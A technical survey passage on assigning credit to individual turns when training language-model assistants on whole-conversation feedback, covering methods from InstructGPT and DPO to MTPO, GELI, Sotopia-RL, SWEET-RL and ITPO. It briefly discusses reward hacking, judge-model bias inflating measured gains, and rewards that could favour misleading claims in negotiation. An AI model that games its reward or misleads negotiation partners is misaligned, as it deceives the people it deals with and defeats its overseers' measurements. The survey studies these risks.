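With a simulator, researchers can gather better evidence about single decisions. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) notes that credit assignment gets harder as interactions get longer. *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* (2026), which describes a voice assistant, assigns credit over a shorter part of the conversation. When a conversation reaches an important intermediate point, the system saves the dialogue and the database and generates several continuations from there. Because the continuations share the same beginning, if one books the hotel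 and another doesn't, the difference must come from what happened after that point.

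## Language-model assistants: from comparing single replies to comparing whole conversations, 2019–2026

Researchers working on MultiWOZ could score conversations with a program because each conversation had a written goal. No such program exists for general-purpose assistants, whose users may want anything from a poem to tax advice. Developers of these assistants went back to human comparisons, as in the work of Christiano and colleagues, but asked people to compare single replies. This avoided the problem of dividing credit between turns but left out most of the information about where a conversation was heading, so several groups have recently returned to judging whole conversations.

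### One score at the end of each reply

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues brought the method to language models in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They gave OpenAI's GPT-2 the beginning of a text, sampled four continuations and asked a person to pick the best. The reward model gives a continuation $y$ of the context $x$ a single number $r(x,y)$ once it is complete. For two continuations, the Bradley–Terry formula applies as before, with these numbers in place of the returns. The language model π then learns to maximise

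$$r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)},$$

where μ is the original model. The second term is the same kind of penalty that Jaques and colleagues used in their chat system. About 5,000 comparisons were enough to change the style of a text. Summaries were harder. After 60,000 comparisons the model mostly copied sentences from the article, and although the labellers liked the results, Ziegler and colleagues suspected them of relying on simple heuristics.

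Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used the same approach for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Their labellers ranked four to nine replies to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. People preferred the replies of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

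*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepMind trained an assistant, Sparrow, using conversations with many turns. People talked to Sparrow, chose between alternative replies, and continued the conversation from the one they had chosen. In reinforcement learning, however, each episode was a single reply to the conversation so far, with the reward given at the end of the reply. One reward model was trained on people's choices, and a second estimated whether Sparrow had broken one of a list of rules. When people tried to make Sparrow break a rule, they succeeded 8% of the time.

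A comparison of two replies to the same context labels a single turn. The two conversations differ only in their last turn, so there is no need to work out which turn made one better. One score still covers all the words in the reply, but the model writes them without interruption, so a user's reaction cannot change the result partway through.

Comparisons between replies in the same context can't show whether one context is better than another, because adding any number $b(x)$ to the reward of every reply in context $x$ leaves the predicted choices unchanged. Replies to a user who is about to give up could get higher rewards than replies to a user who has just named a budget. The sum of these rewards over a conversation therefore doesn't measure how good the conversation was. A judge can try to foresee where each reply will lead, but has to guess.

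Comparing replies to the same context also allows a shortcut. If $\pi^*$ is the best policy under the penalised objective, then

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The last term depends only on the context, so it cancels when both replies have the same context. *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), by Rafailov and colleagues (2023), uses this fact to train a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. When whole conversations are compared, the later turns have different contexts, and the corresponding terms cancel only if the user's replies are deterministic.

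### Preferences between complete conversations

In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Shani and colleagues (2024) have a judge compare two finished conversations that began the same way. They argue that a judge can hardly evaluate a reply without seeing what follows. For example, a car dealer's high opening price may look like a mistake but lead to a better sale.

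They also drop the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that every conversation has a score. Suppose judges prefer teaching style A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 70% of the time. No scores can produce such a cycle. Shani and colleagues instead look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time:

$$\pi^*\in\arg\max_\pi\min_{\pi'}P(\pi\succ\pi').$$

In the example, using each style a third of the time achieves this. Such a policy is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two policies compete for the judge's preference. As in the single-reply methods, a penalty with weight α keeps the policy close to the original model μ, and also makes the equilibrium unique.

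To improve single replies, the algorithm, called multi-turn preference optimisation or MTPO, needs a value for each of them. For a reply $y$ to the conversation so far $x$, that value is

$$Q_t(x,y)=\mathbb E\Big[P(\tau\succ\pi_t)-\alpha\sum_{\text{turns from }x\text{ on}}\mathrm{KL}(\pi_t\,\|\,\mu)\;\Big|\;x,y\Big].$$

Here $P(\tau\succ\pi_t)$ is the probability that the judge prefers the finished conversation τ to one that the current policy $\pi_t$ holds from the very beginning. So a reply can be the best available at that point and still have a low value, if the conversation had already gone badly. The policy then changes according to

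$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\mu(y\mid x)^{\alpha\eta}\,\pi_t(y\mid x)^{1-\alpha\eta}\,e^{\eta Q_t(x,y)},$$

where η is the step size. Suppose both the original and the current policy are equally likely to ask a question or to answer at once, and the values are 0.7 for asking and 0.4 for answering. With η = 1, the probability of asking rises from 50% to 57%. The next round needs new values, because the policy's opponent is now the updated version of itself.

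This method never divides a judgement among the turns. In the language-model version, a second network estimates the chance of winning before each turn, and a reply gets credit if the estimate tends to rise after it. The credit therefore depends on many different continuations of similar conversations. If the chances of winning are known exactly, the policy's KL divergence from the equilibrium shrinks at least as fast as $1/t$. This guarantee doesn't cover the language-model version, which estimates those chances and omits a term that limits the size of each update.

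To test the method, Shani and colleagues had Google's Gemini write conversations in which a teacher explains a topic to a student. Some students like discussions, others lectures or hands-on activities, and the teacher doesn't know at the start which the student prefers. They used these conversations to train two small models, one as the teacher and one as the student. They then had Gemini Ultra compare pairs of new conversations, instructing it to value clear and enthusiastic teaching and a student who feels free to ask questions.

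The researchers compared MTPO with two methods based on comparing single replies. In the first, Gemini judged two replies to the same context by their likely effect on the conversation. In the second, the researchers continued the conversation from each reply to the end, and Gemini compared the two completed conversations. They also trained a version that learns a Bradley–Terry reward for whole conversations. The table shows how often another language model, Flan-T5 XL, preferred the method on the left. All the single-reply results in the table use a learned reward.

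| Method | Against supervised training only | Against single replies, judged at once | Against whole conversations, learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single replies, judged at once | 83.6% | – | 39.9% |
| Single replies, judged after continuing | 80.3% | 48.5% | 40.8% |
| Whole conversations, learned reward | 78.8% | 60.1% | – |
| MTPO | 90.9% | 60.8% | 56.7% |
| MTPO with mixed policy | 90.7% | 64.6% | 58.8% |

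The last row shows a variant that competes against a mixture of the current and original policies, which makes the two conversations in a pair less alike.

The method in the second row did worse than both kinds of whole-conversation training, even though its labels came from finished conversations and the judge didn't have to guess what would follow. Shani and colleagues suggest this is because the continuations came from the original policy and became misleading as the policy changed. The comparisons were also only between replies with a shared history, so they gave no information about which histories were worth reaching.

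The table also gives some support for dropping the Bradley–Terry model. Under that model, the results against the supervised model imply that the whole-conversation reward would win about 42% of comparisons with single replies judged immediately, but it won 60%. This doesn't prove that the judge's preferences are cyclic, because averages over varied conversations can produce the same mismatch even if every conversation has a score.

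With Gemini Ultra as the judge, MTPO with the mixed policy beat the method that used a learned reward in 71% of comparisons for a teacher with 770 million parameters and in 86% for one with 3 billion. Because Gemini had also supplied the training labels, this is a fair test of whether the algorithm produces conversations its judge prefers, but it doesn't show whether a real student would learn more. Shani and colleagues describe the work as a proof of concept with small models and simulated environments.

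A second task had a known reward, the price at which a simulated dealer sold a car. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the price reached an average of 58.4. MTPO received only preferences between sales conversations and did about as well, reaching 57.1 with preferences computed from prices and 58.6 with a preference model fitted in advance. The Bradley–Terry reward reached only 53.2, even though the preferences followed the Bradley–Terry model.

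### One rating and a listener's face

Getting enough labels is harder when they come from real people. In *Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) used 1,656 video conversations between people, averaging 31 minutes each. After each conversation, participants rated how positive or negative they had felt, so each rating covered about 160 turns on average.

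Lee and colleagues first tried to divide the rating among the turns using only the text. They used El Asri and colleagues' regression, with a neural network in place of hand-designed features. To save computation, they estimated the sum of the turn rewards from a random sample of turns.

GELI combines a rating of the whole conversation with the listener's facial expressions. A classifier checks the video after each turn, giving 1 for a positive expression and 0 otherwise. The reward model is trained to minimise a weighted average of two errors: how far the turns' rewards are from adding up to the rating, and how far each reward is from the 1 or 0 for that turn. Once trained, the reward model needs only text, so it can be used to train a chatbot without a camera.

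Lee and colleagues used the learned rewards to train Meta's language model Llama 2 and asked crowd workers to judge its replies on 100 conversation excerpts. The table gives the average share of replies that met each criterion.

| Source of the turn rewards | Would talk to it again | Positive | Sensible |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Llama 2) | 28.0% | 26.7% | 80.3% |
| Ratings only | 11.3% | 16.3% | 69.0% |
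| Faces only | 26.0% | 25.3% | 90.0% |
| Ratings and faces | 41.7% | 44.3% | 80.7% |

Training the chatbot on turn rewards learned only from ratings of whole conversations made it much worse, while training it on rewards learned from both ratings and faces improved it. Yet the two reward models predicted the ratings about equally well, with squared errors of 172 and 177, compared with 245 for always predicting the average rating. The ratings barely constrained the rewards for individual turns, which the faces helped determine. Without the faces, the reward model gave nearly every turn the same reward.

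Each system was trained only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance. The crowd workers also had different standards from the people in the videos. Only 17% would have wanted to talk again to the real participants, whose transcribed speech is full of "um" and "yeah". Smiles measure enjoyment, which is a suitable goal for casual chat but would be a risky one for an assistant that sometimes has to give bad news.

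### Asking a language model which turns mattered

A language model can also divide the rating among the speaker's contributions. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025) describes a successor to GELI in which OpenAI's o3-mini receives the whole transcript and the final rating. It is instructed to give each contribution a positive, negative or zero score, so that the scores add up to the rating. A small reward model then learns to predict these scores from the text. In a second version, o3-mini also receives descriptions of the listener's voice, gaze and expression.

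Both versions did about as well as GELI on the video conversations, without a hand-written rule for interpreting faces. In a new comparison with 150 excerpts, crowd workers would have talked again to the original Llama 2 in 16% of cases, to GELI in 23%, and to the two new versions in 20% and 21%. On a separate set of machine-written social dialogues, the text-only version mostly did not beat the original model. On emotional support conversations, the version with behavioural cues raised willingness to talk again from 17% to 40%, but the share of sensible replies fell from 92% to 77%.

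The scores also added up to the ratings much more accurately, with an error of about 25 instead of 172. This is weak evidence that the credit went to the right turns, since o3-mini was told the rating and instructed to match it. The text-only version gave no more reward to turns that made the listener smile than to other turns. In one conversation, a speaker asked whether the other person had finished college. The question seemed friendly from the text alone and got a neutral or slightly positive reward, but the version that included the listener's reaction gave it a clearly negative one. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* reports that small changes in the instructions' wording can change the rewards significantly.

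Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Sotopia-RL*, applied the idea to simulated social situations such as negotiations, in which both parties have private goals. GPT-4o scores how well an agent achieved its goal in the whole conversation. It then rereads the conversation and gives each utterance a contribution $A_t$ between 0 and 1. The reward is

$$r_t=G\,A_t,$$

where $G$ is the score for the whole conversation. A reward model learns to predict $r_t$ from the conversation up to that point, and the agent trains on one turn at a time.

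Yu and colleagues compared this with other ways of dividing the score, measuring goal achievement from 0 to 10 on a difficult set of tasks. An agent that only imitated GPT-4o's conversations scored 6.76. Giving every utterance the full score lowered this to 5.61. Giving the score to one selected utterance led to 6.64, and dividing it into shares that had to add up to the total led to 6.74. Scoring each utterance without that requirement led to 7.21, the only improvement over imitation. Requiring the shares to add up to the total, as most methods since 2011 have done, therefore did not help here. One possible reason is that several utterances can each be essential, but when the total is fixed, giving more credit to one leaves less for the others.

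The full method, which also rewards building a relationship and learning new information, reached 7.81. It rescales each type of reward to between 0 and 1. If it takes the minimum and maximum from a single conversation, the overall score $G$ cancels out, so the best utterance in a failed negotiation earns as much as the best one in a successful negotiation.

Another comparison shows most clearly the benefit of judging whole conversations. When GPT-4o could read only the conversation up to each utterance, the agent trained on its labels scored 6.69, slightly below imitation. When GPT-4o could read the whole conversation, the agent scored 7.81. The same model produced both sets of labels, so the difference came from seeing the rest of the conversation.

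However, GPT-4o also did the final scoring, and human raters saw much less improvement. Compared with an earlier method that had no turn rewards, the full method gained 0.97 points in GPT-4o's ratings and 0.48 in human ratings. Adding the two social rewards to the goal reward raised GPT-4o's ratings by 0.60 points but human ratings by only 0.09. Yu and colleagues conclude from the human ratings, and from tests with several other evaluators and conversation partners, that no reward hacking took place. The human ratings confirm an improvement, but they also suggest that about half of the gain measured by GPT-4o reflects its own preferences.

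Different language models gave similar labels, with correlations above 0.7. The labels therefore don't depend on one model's quirks, though models with similar training could share a bias. Yu and colleagues mention that a misleading claim may help an agent win a negotiation. A method that accurately credits whatever helped would encourage such claims.

### A critic that knows the answer

In *SWEET-RL*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2025) learned a reward for each turn from pairs of whole conversations, without asking a language model to explain the outcome. In their main task, an assistant must write a Python function from a vague description. It can question a simulated colleague for up to ten rounds and succeeds only if the function passes ten hidden tests. The training data are 15,000 recorded conversations.

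For two conversations about the same task, the one with the better result counts as preferred. The critic, a language model $\pi_\theta$, gives each reply the value

$$A_\theta(o_t,a_t,c)=\frac1L\sum_{l=1}^{L}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t^l\mid o_t,a_t^{1:l-1},c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t^l\mid o_t,a_t^{1:l-1},c)},$$

where $o_t$ is the conversation so far, $a_t^l$ is the $l$-th of the reply's $L$ tokens, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the critic before training. The critic also receives $c$, the correct program, which the assistant never sees. Training adds up these values over each conversation and applies the Bradley–Terry loss, as in the methods for robots and games. This uses the same ratio as DPO, but as a value for a turn instead of a direct way of training the assistant.

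Zhou and colleagues then return to comparing single replies. They sample 16 replies at each turn, rank them with the critic, and use DPO to train the assistant to prefer replies from the top half to those from the bottom half. The critic's rankings replace a human labeller's comparisons between two replies, but they also reflect how whole conversations tend to end.

The table shows how often an assistant based on Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, wrote a correct program.

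| Training method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22.4% |
| Copying successful conversations | 28.2% |
| DPO on whole conversations, no critic | 34.4% |
| SWEET-RL | 40.4% |
| SWEET-RL, critic without the correct program | 31.2% |
| SWEET-RL, critic with a separate output for the value | 36.2% |
| SWEET-RL, summing over tokens instead of averaging | 3.6% |

With SWEET-RL, the small model scored 40.4%, the same as GPT-4o. But when the critic wasn't given the correct program, the model did worse than it did with no critic. Dividing the result among turns therefore helped only because the critic could check whether a question or draft moved towards the known answer. CASPI's reward network had a similar advantage because it received the user's goal. An emotional support conversation or a request for advice usually has no correct answer to give the critic.

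The method also needs a fair amount of data. It did worse than DPO on whole conversations when it had 3,000 conversations, and overtook DPO only when it had more. These rewards can also easily go wrong. In the last row, where they weren't averaged over a reply's length, the assistant's replies kept getting shorter until it could solve almost nothing.

Zhou and colleagues also gave an untrained copy of the same Llama model the correct program and had it choose between replies. Its choices were better than taking the first reply but much worse than the trained critic's. The length and format of the replies easily swayed its choices. GPT-4o and o3-mini are stronger, so their biases may be smaller, but this result is a reason to check a language model's credit assignments before training on them.

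### Turn rewards tested against human judgement

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, checked learned turn rewards against people's opinions of the turns, which most earlier dialogue research had not done. Their method, ITPO, needs only a score for the whole conversation, between 0 and 1. As in SWEET-RL, a second language model provides the values. The value $v_k$ of turn $k$ is the sum of scaled log-ratios over its tokens, and training adjusts the model so that

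$$\sigma\Big(\sum_k v_k\Big)$$

predicts the score. The reward model keeps learning from new conversations while the assistant trains.

The scale of these values drifts during training, so a second version, Norm-ITPO, uses them only to divide the score $R$:

$$\tilde r_k=R\,\frac{e^{v_k/\eta}}{\sum_j e^{v_j/\eta}}.$$

If the score is 0.8, η is 1, and three turns have values of 2, 1 and 0, the turns receive rewards of 0.53, 0.20 and 0.07. A very small η gives nearly all of the score to the turn with the highest value, and a very large η divides it almost equally.

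The researchers tested a small assistant with 3 billion parameters on math tutoring, helping write a document, and recommending medical treatment. A larger language model played the user, who withheld some of the necessary information. The table shows results with an algorithm that compares each conversation with others on the same task.

| How turns were rewarded | Correct maths answers | Similarity to the target document (BLEU) | Diagnosis score |
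|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 25.8% | 25.0 | 25.5 |
| Every turn gets the whole score | 29.1% | 37.4 | 65.1 |
| Score divided at random | 30.0% | 37.8 | 63.2 |
| Score divided by a language model | 28.9% | 42.3 | 66.8 |
| ITPO | 29.1% | 44.6 | 68.4 |
| Norm-ITPO | 32.5% | 44.8 | 69.2 |

Dividing the score randomly among turns did about as well as giving every turn the whole score. The benefit of ITPO therefore comes from how it divides the reward among turns, not merely from giving different turns different rewards. Wang and colleagues report a 34% improvement on mathematics, but their score also penalises long replies. The share of correct answers rose by only 3.4 percentage points.

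To test the methods against human judgement, three experts agreed on the best and worst turns in 32 conversations. Norm-ITPO picked the same turn in 48 of the 64 cases and ITPO in 47, whereas random choice would match about 16. This is good evidence that scores for whole conversations can reveal something about single turns, at least when an assistant keeps producing new conversations. But these conversations had only about four turns, judging by the random match rate of one in four. The video conversations in GELI were about forty times as long, and ratings alone didn't work there.

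Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro agreed with the experts in 58 cases, more often than the learned rewards did. For the training experiments, Wang and colleagues used a much smaller language model to divide the scores because of cost and speed. Their results therefore show that learned rewards can beat a small model, but a stronger model might do better than the learned rewards. The experts also chose turns by the quality of the replies, which is not quite the same as the replies' effect on the outcome.

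When a judge is available for every turn, there is less need to infer anything from the final result. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MICA*, trained emotional support systems in this way. After each reply, a language model updates three numbers that describe how much understanding, emotional support and encouragement a simulated user still needs. If φ is the distance of these numbers from zero, the reward is

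$$r_t=\phi_{t-1}-\phi_t.$$

This is potential shaping, as in El Asri and colleagues' 2012 work, but with the distance instead of the predicted final score. MICA combines each immediate reward with the total of the rewards that follow, so a reply also gets credit for later progress it makes possible.

With a 32-billion-parameter model, MICA raised the score on an emotional-support benchmark from 68.9 to 84.2, compared with 73.6 for training on one result per conversation. But the training environment was adapted from that benchmark. On two other tests of emotional understanding, MICA gained less than two points over the untrained model.

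*VETTA* (2026), published in October, again assigns credit within a reply. Its critic estimates one value for each turn and another for each token. The update subtracts the turn's average token credit from each token's credit, then combines the result with the turn's credit. The subtraction keeps the token credits from changing the credit of the turn as a whole.

### Simulated users and real ones

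Nearly all of these methods use simulated users, because each update may need hundreds of new conversations and collecting them from real people would take far too long. The exceptions, *GELI* and its successor, had fewer than 1,700 rated conversations. Simulation can produce many more labeled conversations, but the simulated users may not behave like people.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared real and simulated customers in customer service tasks. Agents completed 63.6% of tasks with real people and up to 77.8% with language models playing the customer. The simulated customers wrote longer messages, volunteered more details, stayed polite and went along with the agent's mistakes. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) tested 24 simulators on coding and writing tasks and also found a large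 gap between simulated and real behaviour. Combining two simulators with complementary behaviour narrowed the gap somewhat.

This can distort the credit given to individual turns as well as the overall success rate. If a simulated customer states the budget, dates and booking number in the first message, asking for them never improves the result, so a method that learns from results will give such questions little or no reward. An assistant trained this way may fail with a customer who writes only "need to change my flight".

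The simulated colleague in SWEET-RL could cause the opposite error, because it answers questions by looking at the finished program. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a real colleague may have only a general idea of what they want. Questions about details would then be less useful than in training, and the assistant might do better to show a rough draft and ask what is wrong with it.

Some of this can be tested. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) examines how the choice of simulator affects an assistant's later work with people, which is more relevant than whether the simulator sounds human. Developers could also train SWEET-RL's critic and GELI's reward model on recorded conversations with real users, and use simulated users only to give the assistant practice. They would still need to collect new ratings from real users as the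 assistant changed, just as the Atari agents needed new comparisons.
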